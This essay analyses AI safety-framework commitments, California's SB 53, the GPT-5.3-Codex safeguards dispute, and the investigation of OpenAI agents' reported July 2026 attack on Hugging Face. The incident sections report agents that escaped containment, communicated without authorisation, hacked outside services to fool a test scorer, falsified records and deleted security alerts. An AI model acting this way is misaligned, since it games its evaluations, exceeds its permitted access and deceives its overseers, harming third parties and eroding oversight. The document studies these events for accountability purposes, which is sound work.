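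Only the attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53, so a watchdog group can complain but can't take the company to court under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the final law omitted third-party audits.

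A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to get permission or give advance notice, and the law doesn't specify which version governs what the developer did before the change.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to comply. A developer that sincerely misread its own rule might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for the breach.

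### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a report on the testing and safeguards of its new programming model. The card describes the model's launch as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

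OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, sets out the consequences of a High rating. One is that OpenAI must have safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking might escape from a test environment or disable the software that monitors it. The requirement applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a breach could occur before the public release.

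The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had triggered this requirement and did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

OpenAI had already given this reading in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. The note came before the public accusation, though probably after the internal use that the accusation concerned. That makes it a borderline case of pre-emption, but OpenAI relied on the note once the dispute began.

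Four passages in the framework bear on who was right:

| Part of the framework | Extract | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's, because there is no condition about autonomy |
| Risks from High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass safeguards "could compromise OpenAI's ability" to manage other risks | OpenAI's, because it links the danger to autonomy |
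| Entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Either |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | One acceptable claim is that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously" | The Midas Project's, because lack of autonomy is something to prove |

The words OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", describe the risk, not the safeguards. OpenAI argues that a safeguard exists to deal with a risk, so it is unnecessary where the risk can't arise. That is a sensible way to read a safety document, and it may be the intended meaning. The third passage doesn't settle the matter, because it could cover every High model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

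The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists five kinds of claim that could show the safeguards are good enough, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. In the framework's main table, High cybersecurity is the only entry that refers to this appendix. If the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never make the first claim about any of them. Under the Midas Project's reading, the claim clearly has a use, because a developer can rely on a model's lack of autonomy but has to demonstrate it. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only illustrative, as the framework says.

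At least one outside reader had understood the rule in much the same way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, with the qualifier "probably".

In practice, the two sides disagreed mostly about who had to prove what. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not be enough for a formal safeguards report. It would therefore have had trouble meeting the requirement as the Midas Project understood it, but on its own reading it could skip the requirement because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy.

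OpenAI assumed that the model might be High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't make the same assumption about autonomy, where the uncertainty was similar. Yet the system card describes the model's performance in simulated hacking exercises as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. This doesn't establish long-range autonomy, since OpenAI had told the model to attack a simulated network, but the misalignment safeguards are meant for models with this kind of ability.

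OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was "confident" it had complied and that its internal experts had confirmed the results of the substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the text was unclear, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

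The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, but it treats a condition in the description of the risk as if it were in the list of safeguards, where OpenAI could easily have put it.

### What happened afterwards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not known to have taken any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November he sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, and its public nuisance rules.

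The lawsuit may still lead a court to examine OpenAI's safety promises. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the promises deceptive, while OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The court would then consider how ordinary readers would understand a promise much more than what the company privately intended.

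The July attack also made OpenAI's February reading less useful to it. The models involved reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). These were newer models, so the attack shows little about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it suggests that by July the misalignment safeguards were mandatory even on OpenAI's narrower reading.

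OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the clearer wording it promised, but it has published another document that may matter more, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI identifies the document as its framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as a separate account of its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The newer document has no equivalent of the disputed requirement. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level above High, almost word for word, but omits the promise to halt further development until suitable safeguards exist.

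The document is undated, and its date could decide the case. If it was already in force on 5 February, the disputed rule may have been only a voluntary promise, and the attorney general would probably have to argue that OpenAI had misled people about it. If OpenAI adopted the document later, the Preparedness Framework may have been the binding text at the time of the alleged breach. In February, OpenAI reportedly disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether it was binding.

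Separating the documents has a legitimate purpose, because a company may be more willing to promise extra precautions if a mistake won't lead to a fine. But it also lets a developer keep a promise on its website after moving it to a document the law doesn't cover.

### Other thresholds that changed near the time they mattered

OpenAI had already changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had released something similar.

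Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology. The older framework might have allowed this release too, despite the convenient-looking timing, because it measured risk with safeguards in place. In its change log, OpenAI calls that way of measuring risk flawed. The new version also sets conditions for following a rival, such as publicly acknowledging the change and keeping OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the rival's.

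In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The revised standard no longer required protection against some insiders who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic changed the text openly and before the release, so it didn't have to claim that the old wording had always meant something narrower. But a standard restrains a developer less if the developer can weaken it shortly before it applies.

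### How courts read an author's own rules

Courts have long dealt with authors who interpret their own rules. When a US federal agency writes an unclear regulation, judges sometimes accept the agency's reading of it. In Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), a Vietnam veteran who wanted back-dated disability benefits asked the Supreme Court to end this practice. The Court kept it but restricted it considerably.

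Under Kisor, a judge must first try to settle what the regulation means with all the ordinary methods of interpretation, and may defer to the agency's reading only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. That reading must be reasonable, represent the agency's official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment", which rules out a "convenient litigating position" and a new reading that unfairly surprises people.

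Kisor wouldn't bind a California court interpreting a company's framework, but its conditions make a useful test. OpenAI's note would meet some of them, since it was an official statement and OpenAI has expertise in the technical question of how autonomy affects the danger from a hacking model. But a judge might never reach those conditions, because the appendix could settle the framework's meaning without any deference to OpenAI.

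The condition about convenience is harder to apply. OpenAI published its reading before the Midas Project's public accusation, so it didn't invent the reading as a reply. But it announced the reading with the first model the rule would have applied to, when the stricter reading would have put OpenAI in breach. The best evidence of a considered judgment would be drafts or emails from April 2025 that show what the rule's drafters intended, which a court could order OpenAI to produce.

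Treating a developer like an agency also has a more basic problem. Courts defer to agencies partly because Congress gave them the job of making rules and because they answer to an elected government. A developer is the defendant in these disputes and answers mainly to its owners.

Contract law starts from nearly the opposite position. If a term is still unclear after a court has tried the other methods of interpretation, the court can read it against the party that wrote it. The standard example is insurance, where the insurer writes the policy and the customer can't negotiate the wording, so a court can read an unclear term in the customer's favor. California's Civil Code includes this rule.

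The reasoning for interpreting an ambiguous contract against its drafter carries over quite well to a safety framework, although a framework isn't a contract, since the public hasn't agreed to anything or paid for the promise. OpenAI alone chose the words and could have avoided the dispute by adding "for models with long-range autonomy". If a court found the text truly ambiguous, this approach would favor the Midas Project.

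A developer could object that courts usually give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, so that people have fair warning of what is illegal, but that argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself. A more serious objection is that strict readings could discourage developers from promising much. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a cautious legal department could replace specific commitments with vague ones.

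But deference would create a similar incentive. A developer could publish a reassuring rule, benefit from it before it constrained anything, and then say it meant something narrower once it applied. Reading the text against the developer seems better for past conduct, since the developer can always change the rule for the future. It would then have to publish and justify the weaker version, and critics could see what it had given up.

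### When a clarification should count

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Developers write a framework by predicting what future models will be like, so some of the wording is bound to prove unclear when the first real case arrives. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document". It is also much better to clarify the wording publicly, because if OpenAI had applied its narrower reading without telling anyone, outsiders might never have known there was a question. Regulators should be careful not to punish a company more severely for being open.

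The clarification would have been more convincing in the autumn of 2025, when it would have looked like preparation for the new law. OpenAI had issued the framework almost ten months before the release, and the governor had signed SB 53 more than four months before it. Because the clarification came out on release day, it looked like an explanation for a missing safeguard.

The notice was also incomplete because OpenAI put its reading near the end of a long technical report and left the framework unchanged. Anyone who read only the framework would still find a requirement with no condition about autonomy. If the note materially changed the rule, SB 53 gave OpenAI until 7 March to publish a modified framework and justify the change, but if it only explained the rule, there was no deadline. The developer first decides which it was, and a court reviews that decision only if the attorney general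 sues.

OpenAI gave better notice in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

The difference between explaining a rule and changing it matters most for past conduct. A change normally applies from the day the developer makes it, but a clarification is supposed to state what the rule meant all along, so a developer accused of a breach has a strong reason to call its new wording a clarification. A court should judge internal use before 5 February by the text public at the time, and treat OpenAI's note only as evidence of what that text meant. If the drafts from 2025 support the note, OpenAI could publish them without waiting for a court order.

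## Developers' own accounts and the investigations they invite

OpenAI published its reading of a disputed rule in its release-day note on GPT-5.3-Codex, before its critics published theirs. A developer can also be the first to publish an account of an incident. Going first is a bigger advantage in that case, because anyone can read a published rule but usually only the developer can read the incident records.

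A developer that publishes its own account before an investigation begins can shape which dates, cause and vocabulary the investigators start with, even if the account is accurate. Suppose the developer in the blood-thinner case writes a blog post in the first week, explaining that a filter error between 3 and 9 March led to unsuitable answers for a small number of users. A regulator who starts from that post will probably request the logs for those dates, question the engineers who maintain the filter, and write "error" in the case file. If the model had been giving the same advice since January, with the filter catching most of it, the regulator would need some other reason to look that far back.

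It may also have had an excellent reason to publish. Other patients need a warning, and they can't wait eighteen months for one.

### Breaking one's own bad news

Psychologists call it *stealing thunder* when someone discloses bad news about themselves before others can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested the tactic in simulated trials in 1993. In a criminal case, some mock jurors learned a damaging fact about the defendant from the prosecutor, while others heard it first from the defendant's lawyer. The fact hurt the defendant less when the defense raised it first, apparently because the jurors then found the defense more credible.

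Companies seem to benefit in a similar way. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that people rated a company as more credible if it broke the news of its own crisis, and that people who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. But in a 2003 experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams, stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defense was using the tactic on them.

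These experiments compare people who learn the same bad fact from different sources, so they are better evidence of how early disclosure affects a reputation than of how it affects an investigation. A developer that discloses an incident chooses which facts to release and when, and an investigator who trusts it slightly more for disclosing may be somewhat less thorough in checking its account.

### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's report

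The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The public first learned of it on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It didn't know which model was responsible, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test that its agents were taking, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face told them that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its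 investigation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI learned it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and deserves credit for doing so that quickly. But it had less choice than it seems, because Hugging Face had the server name and would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

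OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but it was already confident about the models' motive. "All evidence" suggested that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to a benchmark called ExploitGym, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate but generous, because the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

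Fortune (2026) repeated the motive the next day, describing a plot "intended to steal the answers", and The Decoder gave the same explanation a week later. Journalists had little choice but to repeat it, because only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning at that point.

Pressure for more detail grew within days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had since published a 23-page post-mortem, with contributions from OpenAI, and that OpenAI had added a short update to its own post. In the update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

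On 5 August, in a last-minute talk at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI revealed that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that their attack on OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. The account of 21 July had mentioned neither fact.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a 91-page analysis. Over five weeks, the public account had expanded from a single test that went wrong to a problem that OpenAI's staff had first noticed in the spring.

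OpenAI had less control over the vocabulary. Fortune was calling the attack a "warning shot" on 22 July, and OpenAI adopted the phrase in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary of the August report. But OpenAI's accounts still consistently emphasize that the models "circumvented controls" and that the company investigated and responded. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* usefully distinguishes between what the models did, what the system around them permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. OpenAI's July account contained much more about the models than about the system OpenAI had built around them.

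### The terms of the outside investigation

On 28 July METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents like this one, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to conduct one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

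OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, explaining that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about matters such as which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

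The agreement excluded everything else, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also omitted three topics from METR's proposal of 28 July: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. As a result, the investigation covered the agents but almost none of OpenAI's own conduct.

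The end date greatly affected what the investigation covered. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in Tech Policy Press that the public particularly needed to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the attack and before OpenAI discovered it. That period, roughly 13 to 19 July, began just as the investigators' scope ended. OpenAI's own report does cover it, and includes the unflattering finding that the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but METR and Redwood didn't check that part. OpenAI says that outside advisers helped to validate its findings about its own network, but it hired those advisers.

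OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It withheld some context about how it had trained the main model. It also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private draft had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others. The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and in response to its comments they made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, although their work had informed it.

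They had one clever protection, a statement at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They could have changed that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, and readers would at least have known that something was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement.

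These terms were better than some earlier ones. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for its gpt-oss model under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post for OpenAI's "review and approval", as METR (2025) disclosed at the top. A developer has more power if it can approve a whole post than if it can only remove confidential details, especially if the reviewers can tell readers when a removal matters.

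### What the second and third visits changed

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 *transcripts*, each a record of everything one agent did and reasoned, and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a sensible way to find relevant material but can't show how much relevant material the search missed.

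The investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered by using a separate collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to each other. They drew messages from it at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could match only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

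On 3 August the investigators offered either to wait for more complete data or to publish sooner with a clear warning about the gaps, and OpenAI chose to have them publish sooner. After it saw the low figure, OpenAI was free to let it stand, but it invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, and the probable author of another six.

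A regulator could run the same check in the blood-thinner case. It could take 100 complaints it had received directly from users, with the time and wording of each conversation, and look for those conversations in the logs the developer handed over. If 70 were missing, it would know not to rely on the developer's count of affected patients.

The investigators used the fuller data to revise the public account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

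On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. If they had published after the planned two days, they would have missed the falsification, and readers would have had no reason to question the records' accuracy.

The documents OpenAI published the same day are not quite consistent about the motive. In its technical report, OpenAI still gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of a model "directly finding or stealing the solution". In the summary on its website, it acknowledges that many agents kept attacking days after finding the correct answer. Someone who read only the technical report would get an account close to the July version.

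This could matter legally because, under California's SB 53, an event that causes no actual harm can be a reportable incident only if the model deceived its developer. An agent that studies the scorer and experiments with false records comes closer to deceiving its developer than one that cheats by stealing test answers. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim in altering their records was to trick the automated scorer, not people. It is unclear whether fooling a company's scoring program counts as deceiving the company, a question few people would have thought to ask based on the July account.

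Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lie, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one. More time might have reduced this weakness. The obvious remedy would be to repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, but this would require OpenAI's permission to take the transcripts elsewhere.

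### Disagreement about the precedent

Wijk and colleagues wrote, with good reason, that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. No law required OpenAI to give them access, but it shared more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning while its own staff were busy with the same incident. It invited them back twice when their work showed that the data was incomplete, and it let them publish a finding that contradicted its first account.

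In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that it depends on good relationships with developers and knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it suppressed a finding. Even so, a court would not accept a judge who needed the defendant's consent to hear future cases.

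Less than two weeks after publication, Fortune (2026) reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had apparently run a message board on a German wiki. Researchers saw evidence that OpenAI employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down, but OpenAI had apparently not disclosed it. The article renewed questions about the July review. OpenAI had set the review's terms, limited it to roughly the week of the breach, and allowed only a few days on site. The investigators could hardly have found the German episode, because the agreement left out the question of a wider pattern.

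US Representative Greg Casar made a related complaint in a follow-up letter to OpenAI, writing that "six days of supervised access is not public release" and calling the investigators "hand-picked". OpenAI did pick the investigators, but it chose people with a record of publishing unwelcome findings about AI models.

Arnold and Llerena were more concerned about the lack of any alternative. In comments reported by Common Dreams, they noted that after a plane crash, government experts arrive with legal power to compel evidence and preserve records. No agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI, and as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration to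 open an independent investigation with support from outside auditors.

Both sides are partly right, because the investigation is an excellent precedent for studying how AI agents behave but a poor one for judging a company. Without it, the public would probably still believe the story about stolen answers. The danger is that people will treat it as a good precedent for both, and that the next developer will cite its own two-day review as evidence that outsiders have investigated.

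### What the reports did for the lawsuits

The legal nonprofit LASST sued in September, and California's attorney general followed on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The investigators' report will be of limited use on that point, because it doesn't assess the safeguards. OpenAI's own report is much more useful, since it lists the warnings that OpenAI's staff received:

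| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
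| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and made security changes, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests |

A claimant would normally spend months requesting documents to assemble a list like this. US courts generally allow a claimant to use an opponent's own published statements as evidence, so California can quote it. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it used "should" in the same sentence of its website summary. A lawyer for the state would much prefer "should", because it suggests that OpenAI fell short of what it ought to have done.

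But the report also outlines a defense. OpenAI describes the attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and emphasizes that the agents used previously unknown security flaws. If a court accepted that description, it would be harder to call the attack foreseeable. OpenAI therefore supplied much of the evidence against itself along with its preferred interpretation, on which no court or regulator has yet ruled.

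Some of the underlying work may stay confidential. OpenAI told the public that the security firm CrowdStrike had helped to validate its findings. The technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts OpenAI retained "to assist counsel". US companies often arrange investigations this way because documents that lawyers commission in preparation for a lawsuit can be exempt from disclosure. Courts don't always accept the exemption. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. If OpenAI relies publicly on CrowdStrike's conclusions, a judge may be reluctant to let it withhold the analysis behind them.

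Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also hadn't published the specific prompt it gave the agents, and that its report had much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. The investigators filled part of this gap by describing the instructions, which told the agents to use one intended method and warned that other approaches would fail the test. This detail both helps and hurts OpenAI, since it shows that the company had set a limit and that the agents ignored it.

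European regulators seem to want more than the published reports. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes by its own agents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are wrong, the Commission could demand the records that California has so far seen only in summary.

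The early reports have probably helped the people suing OpenAI more than hindered them. They gave outsiders a timeline, the names of the systems involved and a good idea of which documents to request. For that reason, the next developer's lawyers might advise it to publish less. If candor mainly leads to lawsuits, developers will be less candid, and the public will learn about the next attack only from its victim. The patient in the blood-thinner case has only a screenshot, but the victim here was a technology company with its own logs of more than 17,000 events, which made it hard for OpenAI to give a very different account.

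### How crash investigators handle manufacturers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and some serious road accidents, has long faced the same problem. It needs help from manufacturers, who know their products best but may be to blame for the accident. It handles this by making the manufacturer a *party* to the investigation. The company's engineers work alongside the board's and see evidence as it comes in, and the company can propose its own findings at the end. In return, it agrees not to release information about the investigation without the board's approval. A party can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it.

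The NTSB has enforced this rule against large companies. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla announced that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and later said that the crash could have happened only if Huang wasn't paying attention. In April the board removed Tesla from the investigation for releasing information before the board had checked it. Tesla replied that it had chosen to withdraw because the rule kept safety information from the public.

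In 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, but also that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier and that Tesla's system for monitoring drivers' attention was ineffective. Tesla's early statements were partly right, but they had drawn attention to the driver.

Boeing received a lighter penalty. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. In June a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public details of the investigation and discussed possible causes. The NTSB objected that Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a search for the person who had worked on the panel. Boeing remained a party to the investigation, but it lost access to the information the board was gathering and the right to question witnesses at the public hearing. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing's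 failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

Compared with the investigation at OpenAI, the NTSB's system reverses most of the important powers:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
| How investigators get records | They ask, and the company decides | The board can issue subpoenas |
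| Who controls publication | OpenAI can remove non-public information | The board |
| Whether the company can explain the cause first | Yes, and OpenAI did so five weeks earlier | No, unless the board approves |

The NTSB's model also has problems. At the end of the 1990s, the research institute RAND reviewed the party system at the board's request and warned of a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer that helps investigators may use what it learns to prepare its defense in court. Federal law also bars claimants from using the board's conclusions about cause in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use much of the factual evidence. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but a family that sues has to prove the cause again. A full investigation also typically takes one to two years.

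Tesla's objection also deserves an answer, since early publication can protect people. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month that gives facts but no conclusion about the cause, and its rules allow a manufacturer to repair its product and share the information needed for the repair. A similar system for AI would have let OpenAI warn the owners of the compromised accounts at once, report the security flaws to the software's maker, and admit in July that its agents were responsible, but OpenAI would have had to leave the agents' motive to the investigators.

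## Commitments that regulators accept instead of a finding

A regulator that can fine a company may end a case with a commitments decision, which makes the company's promises binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. Three Italian investigations of chatbot companies have ended this way.

### From opening a case to closing it

The details vary between countries, but the procedure usually goes like this:

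1. The regulator opens a case and tells the company which rule it may have broken.
2. The company offers changes, often while denying that it broke anything.
3. The regulator assesses whether the changes would remove its concern, and may push for better ones.
4. It makes the promises binding and closes the case, with no finding of a breach and no fine for the original conduct.
5. The company reports back on what it has done. If it breaks a promise, the regulator can fine it or reopen the case.

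In the blood-thinner case, the developer might promise to send every question about missed doses to a pharmacist and to test this each quarter. If it stopped sending them a year later, the regulator would only have to show that the developer had broken its promise, which is easier than proving that the original advice was unlawful. If the developer had instead patched the model quietly, the regulator would have no such promise to enforce.

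The patient would get a safer chatbot, but no official statement that the old one broke the law.

### DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, opened cases between April and June 2025 against DeepSeek of China, Mistral AI of France and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that offers access to several other companies' chatbots. It alleged that all three had told users too little about *hallucinations*, answers containing false or invented information. Leaving out important information can be an unfair commercial practice under Italy's Consumer Code. According to PPC Land (2026), AGCM applied the code even to free chatbots because it regards choosing to use one as a commercial decision.

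DeepSeek replied that it already had a warning under its chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only". The warning was in English, even for people who wrote in Italian. DeepSeek also said that no company knows how to eliminate hallucinations. Mistral argued that everybody knows chatbots make things up and that its help center had a whole page about it. It also argued that Italian consumer law didn't apply to its chatbot, Le Chat, before 29 May 2025, when it began to promote the service in Italy. AGCM didn't have to rule on these arguments because each company offered changes.

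| | DeepSeek | Mistral AI | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 2 April 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| Promises accepted | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| Permanent warning in Italian by the chat box | Always verify the answers, which may contain inaccuracies | Le Chat can make mistakes, so check the answers | Answers may not be accurate, so verify them |
| Other promises | Extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers, terms of use in Italian, technical work to reduce hallucinations | Fuller terms of use in Italian, more links to them, whole website in Italian | Terms of use in Italian, clear statement that the app is a single interface to other companies' models |
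| Time to carry them out | 90 days | Four months for the website, with the rest already done | 60 days |
| Time to report to AGCM | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

AGCM announced the three closures together on 30 April 2026. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) states that the authority closed the cases "without a finding of infringement", and AGCM imposed no fines. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. If it does so repeatedly, AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen a case if the facts change or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

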